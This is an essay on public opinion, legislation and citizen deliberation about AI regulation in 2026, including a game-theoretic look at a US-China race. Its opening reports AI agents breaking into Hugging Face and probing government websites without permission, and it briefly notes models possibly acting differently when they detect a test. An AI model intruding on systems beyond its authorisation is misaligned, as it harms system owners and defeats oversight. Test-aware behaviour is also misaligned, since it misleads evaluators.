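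On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all described models breaking into or probing outside systems without permission. OpenAI's models had reached American and Australian government websites.

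Legislators responded within days. On 23 July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). On 3 September, another bipartisan pair proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and the Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November.

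The Kill Switch Act also shows the danger of drafting in a hurry. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill counts only incidents outside structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill, read literally, might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act took four months longer but may be better targeted. Lau and colleagues say it would expand incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones.

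The companies changed course mostly in September. Early that month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Dario Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman agreed the same day. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and said three days later that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra. The voluntary White House Accord followed on 29 September.

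Two polls found widespread unease about the pace of AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that half of voters surveyed thought AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll that put the figure at 64% of Americans. Different pollsters ran the two polls, so the gap doesn't establish that opinion changed.

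### What the incidents did not cause

Public support for AI rules was already high before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 July, the day before the disclosure, found that 78% of Americans wanted AI programs that make critical decisions, such as hiring, to pass a government test first. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that 77% favoured government audits of such programs in 2024 and 78% a year later. The incidents may have made people care more about AI without changing their position on regulating it.

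Some of the legislation was also already in development. The FRONTIER Act appeared on the same day as the Kill Switch Act but grew out of a draft from June. California's legislature had been considering its September laws on AI evaluators and auditors since 2025. But LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that Coxon's resignation largely motivated talks on a new Senate bill between the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune.

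OpenAI's pause isn't clear evidence of public pressure either, because a company whose agents keep breaking into other people's computers has its own legal and commercial reasons to stop them.

In Kingdon's terms, Congress now has a recognised problem and several proposals, but the politics are only half favourable. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) expects the new Congress to investigate and withhold money but not to enact a different AI policy without the president's signature. Some oversight has started without a law, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. If Congress moved as fast as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, it would pass an AI law in December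 2027.

### Can voters judge technical rules?

A safety rule can fail on details that take years to learn. Its drafters need to know what a test measures, whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and how a developer might evade a threshold. Few voters have thought about these questions. Some sociologists go further and call public opinion an artefact, because pollsters choose and frame the questions, then demand answers. Politicians who followed those answers could pass rules that sound strict but have no effect.

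In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens should choose a society's aims and leave officials and experts to find the means. Citizens would then decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for faster medical research, because that is a question about aims, on which engineers have no special authority. Engineers would decide how many times to repeat a test.

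In practice, aims and means are hard to separate. Suppose a test wrongly holds back one safe model in 20 and lets through one dangerous model in 100. A stricter pass mark would stop more dangerous models but also hold back more safe ones. Experts can estimate both error rates, but choosing the mark means deciding how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a disaster. The public therefore needs someone to explain the choice honestly. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or the industry to deal with AI guardrails.

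### What people conclude after a weekend of study

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a cross-section of the public, give them balanced briefings, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers both surveys without taking part in the discussion, which helps researchers separate the effects of the discussion from those of the news.

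Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a community forum on AI chatbots with Meta in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in four countries considered 38 proposals over a weekend, and 1,108 others formed the control groups. Participants were somewhat more positive about AI afterwards.

| Country | Participants | Thought AI had a positive impact, before | After |
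|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 402 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 414 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 393 | 49.8% | 54.4% |

The share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. The views of people who used chatbots and people who didn't generally moved closer together. This suggests that voters who learn more about AI could develop more specific worries without turning against the technology, which would suit a movement that wants rules.

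But the participants discussed how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should seem human, not how companies should train frontier models. Meta, which makes chatbots, chose the countries. Only 9.4% of the people first interviewed went on to take part. The researchers weighted the results by age, gender and education, but that can't fully correct the results if participants were unusually interested in AI.

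A Swiss assembly gave its members more time and let them write their own proposals. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland. They received 734 replies, found 177 people willing to attend and drew 40 by a weighted lottery. Over four days in November 2025, those 40 wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for human-made work. The members wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves, but also wanted society to benefit from the technology. The organisers surveyed opinion only before the assembly, so the survey can't show whether anyone's mind changed.

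The members' proposals were about aims and institutions, which is roughly what Christiano would leave to citizens. The assembly didn't try to set the pass mark for a safety test, so it doesn't show whether 40 people could do that too.

### Why a panel is not a movement

A panel shows what people might think under conditions that almost no voter has. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the "considered judgment" of a deliberative poll belongs to a hypothetical public, and that participants still choose from options somebody else wrote. In an election, voters learn about AI from friends, news and advertisements paid for by the two super PAC networks, and nobody vets these sources for balance.

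Panels also don't test how much participants care about AI compared with other issues. A participant may favour audits after a weekend of discussion and still vote on the cost of living. And a panel cannot punish anyone for ignoring it. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab gathered 52 Coloradans and 202 people from across the country to consider the proposals in Colorado's AI Act, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Seven months later, the state replaced the act with a weaker law.

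Some reformers want to make panels permanent. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a properly funded standing assembly for Britain. That would meet part of the objection about knowledge, because members could revisit a rule as the technology changed. But it would be slow, and DemocracyNext, which promotes such assemblies, accepts that they take a lot of resources and are hard to scale. A movement could campaign for an assembly and promise to defend its conclusions, but it would then have to accept conclusions it disliked.

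### Would strict rules hand the lead to China?

American rules bind American developers. If those rules delay them by a year, a Chinese developer that is no more careful might build the same dangerous system first, and American voters would have no influence over how it was used. A movement could therefore get its rules passed at home and still leave the world less safe.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, reply that both countries would prefer a shared slowdown to a race if each could trust the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and be sure of catching a hare, which is a smaller meal.

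Suppose each country values a shared slowdown at 4, racing while the other slows down at 3, a race between both at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better once *p* is above two-thirds, so good inspections could be enough to end the race. But if racing while the other slows down were worth 5, the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better however much they trust each other.

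The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a lead in AI matters. Someone who expects the winner to lose control of its system will value a lead much less than someone who sees AI mainly as a weapon. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators hired by the AI companies can't reassure a rival government, and propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, as a trusted witness. Its members might well be trusted, but they could report only what inspectors had seen, and Beijing would have to let the inspectors in.

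How much a rule shortens a country's lead also depends on the type of rule. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. An audit that delays each release by a month but lets work on the next model continue would reduce their lead in released products to five months, where it would stay. A halt to training would eliminate the whole lead in six months.

### Demands that work in one country

| Demand | Can one country win it alone? | Main gap |
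|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm from products sold at home | Yes | Free foreign models with no seller to sue |
| Worker protection | Yes | Employers may move some jobs abroad |
| Audits before release | Mostly | Models that companies use only internally, abroad |
| Limits on data centres | Only over where they stand | Construction elsewhere |
| Pause in frontier training | No | Rivals that keep training |

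A foreign company that wants American customers has to accept American liability law. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let people sue developers when an AI system does something that would be unlawful if a person did it. Worker protection depends even less on where the developer is based, because it applies to the workplace and not to the model. California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Newsom signed on 30 September, stops employers from leaving disciplinary and firing decisions to AI alone, whether the software came from San Francisco or Hangzhou.

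A movement that wants to slow frontier training needs an international agreement, and the July survey found large majorities in both parties for a treaty on large-scale AI programs. In the meantime, campaigners could demand tighter controls on chip exports, which would preserve the American lead and leave more time for safety work. The Trump administration has opposed binding safety rules, yet in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, though none had shipped. In November the leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Tighter controls could make a shared slowdown harder to negotiate if Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back.

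### Bargaining from Britain

LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (April 2026) argues that Britain can't copy American politicians who treat AI as a harm to resist, because it sells services to the world and depends heavily on American technology investment. If Britain limited AI development or shut out the big companies, it would lose the economic benefits and its influence in Washington and San Francisco. The article recommends sharing the gains, protecting workers from sudden job losses and giving AI companies reasons to reduce their effect on the climate.

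This is a sensible case against a British halt, and most of what it recommends is on the list of demands that one country can meet. Its weakness is that a country gets little from a bargain if everyone knows it can't refuse. The government would need something to withhold, such as public contracts, planning permission or access to health data. Without public pressure, ministers who want investment also have little reason to ask the companies for anything in return, though LabourList worries that such pressure will make politicians follow short-lived shifts in opinion.

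### Campaigns in Europe

European campaigners have won some rules. In 2021 a coalition of digital rights groups called Reclaim Your Face started a petition for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. The petition fell far short of the million signatures that would have obliged the European Commission to respond. But the groups also lobbied over the AI Act, which bars police from using live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding missing people. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, a local party that opposed a Meta data centre won the council election in March 2022, and Meta dropped the project that summer.

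Rules won in Europe can also spread abroad. Under the "Brussels effect", companies follow European rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. The EU hoped its AI Act would have this effect, as its privacy law did, but Tran thinks lobbying by technology companies, resistance from member states and American trade pressure have diluted it. If so, European campaigners have a stake in American elections, since a movement that changed the American government's position could reduce that pressure.

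### The limits in China

Nobody could build a PauseAI or a Guardrails Alliance in China. Independent groups need official approval to register, the police supervise foreign nonprofits, and the Communist Party treats organising across regions as a threat. Officials do respond to some complaints. In 2020 a Chinese magazine described how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders to break traffic laws to meet deadlines. Regulators later told the companies to loosen the deadlines and wrote protections for such workers into national rules on algorithms. But in February 2021 the police detained Chen Guojiang, a rider who had organised thousands of others through online chat groups.

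Local protest can work too, though it can have the familiar side effect of moving the risk elsewhere. In 2007 residents of Xiamen marched against a planned chemical plant, and the authorities moved it to a poorer area along the coast, where it exploded in 2015.

Since 2023, China has required companies to submit many public chatbots for a security review, which deals largely with what the chatbots may say. Any limit on frontier training there would have to come through officials and the scientists who advise them, so even committed movement-builders would have to rely on the technocratic approach for China's half of an agreement.
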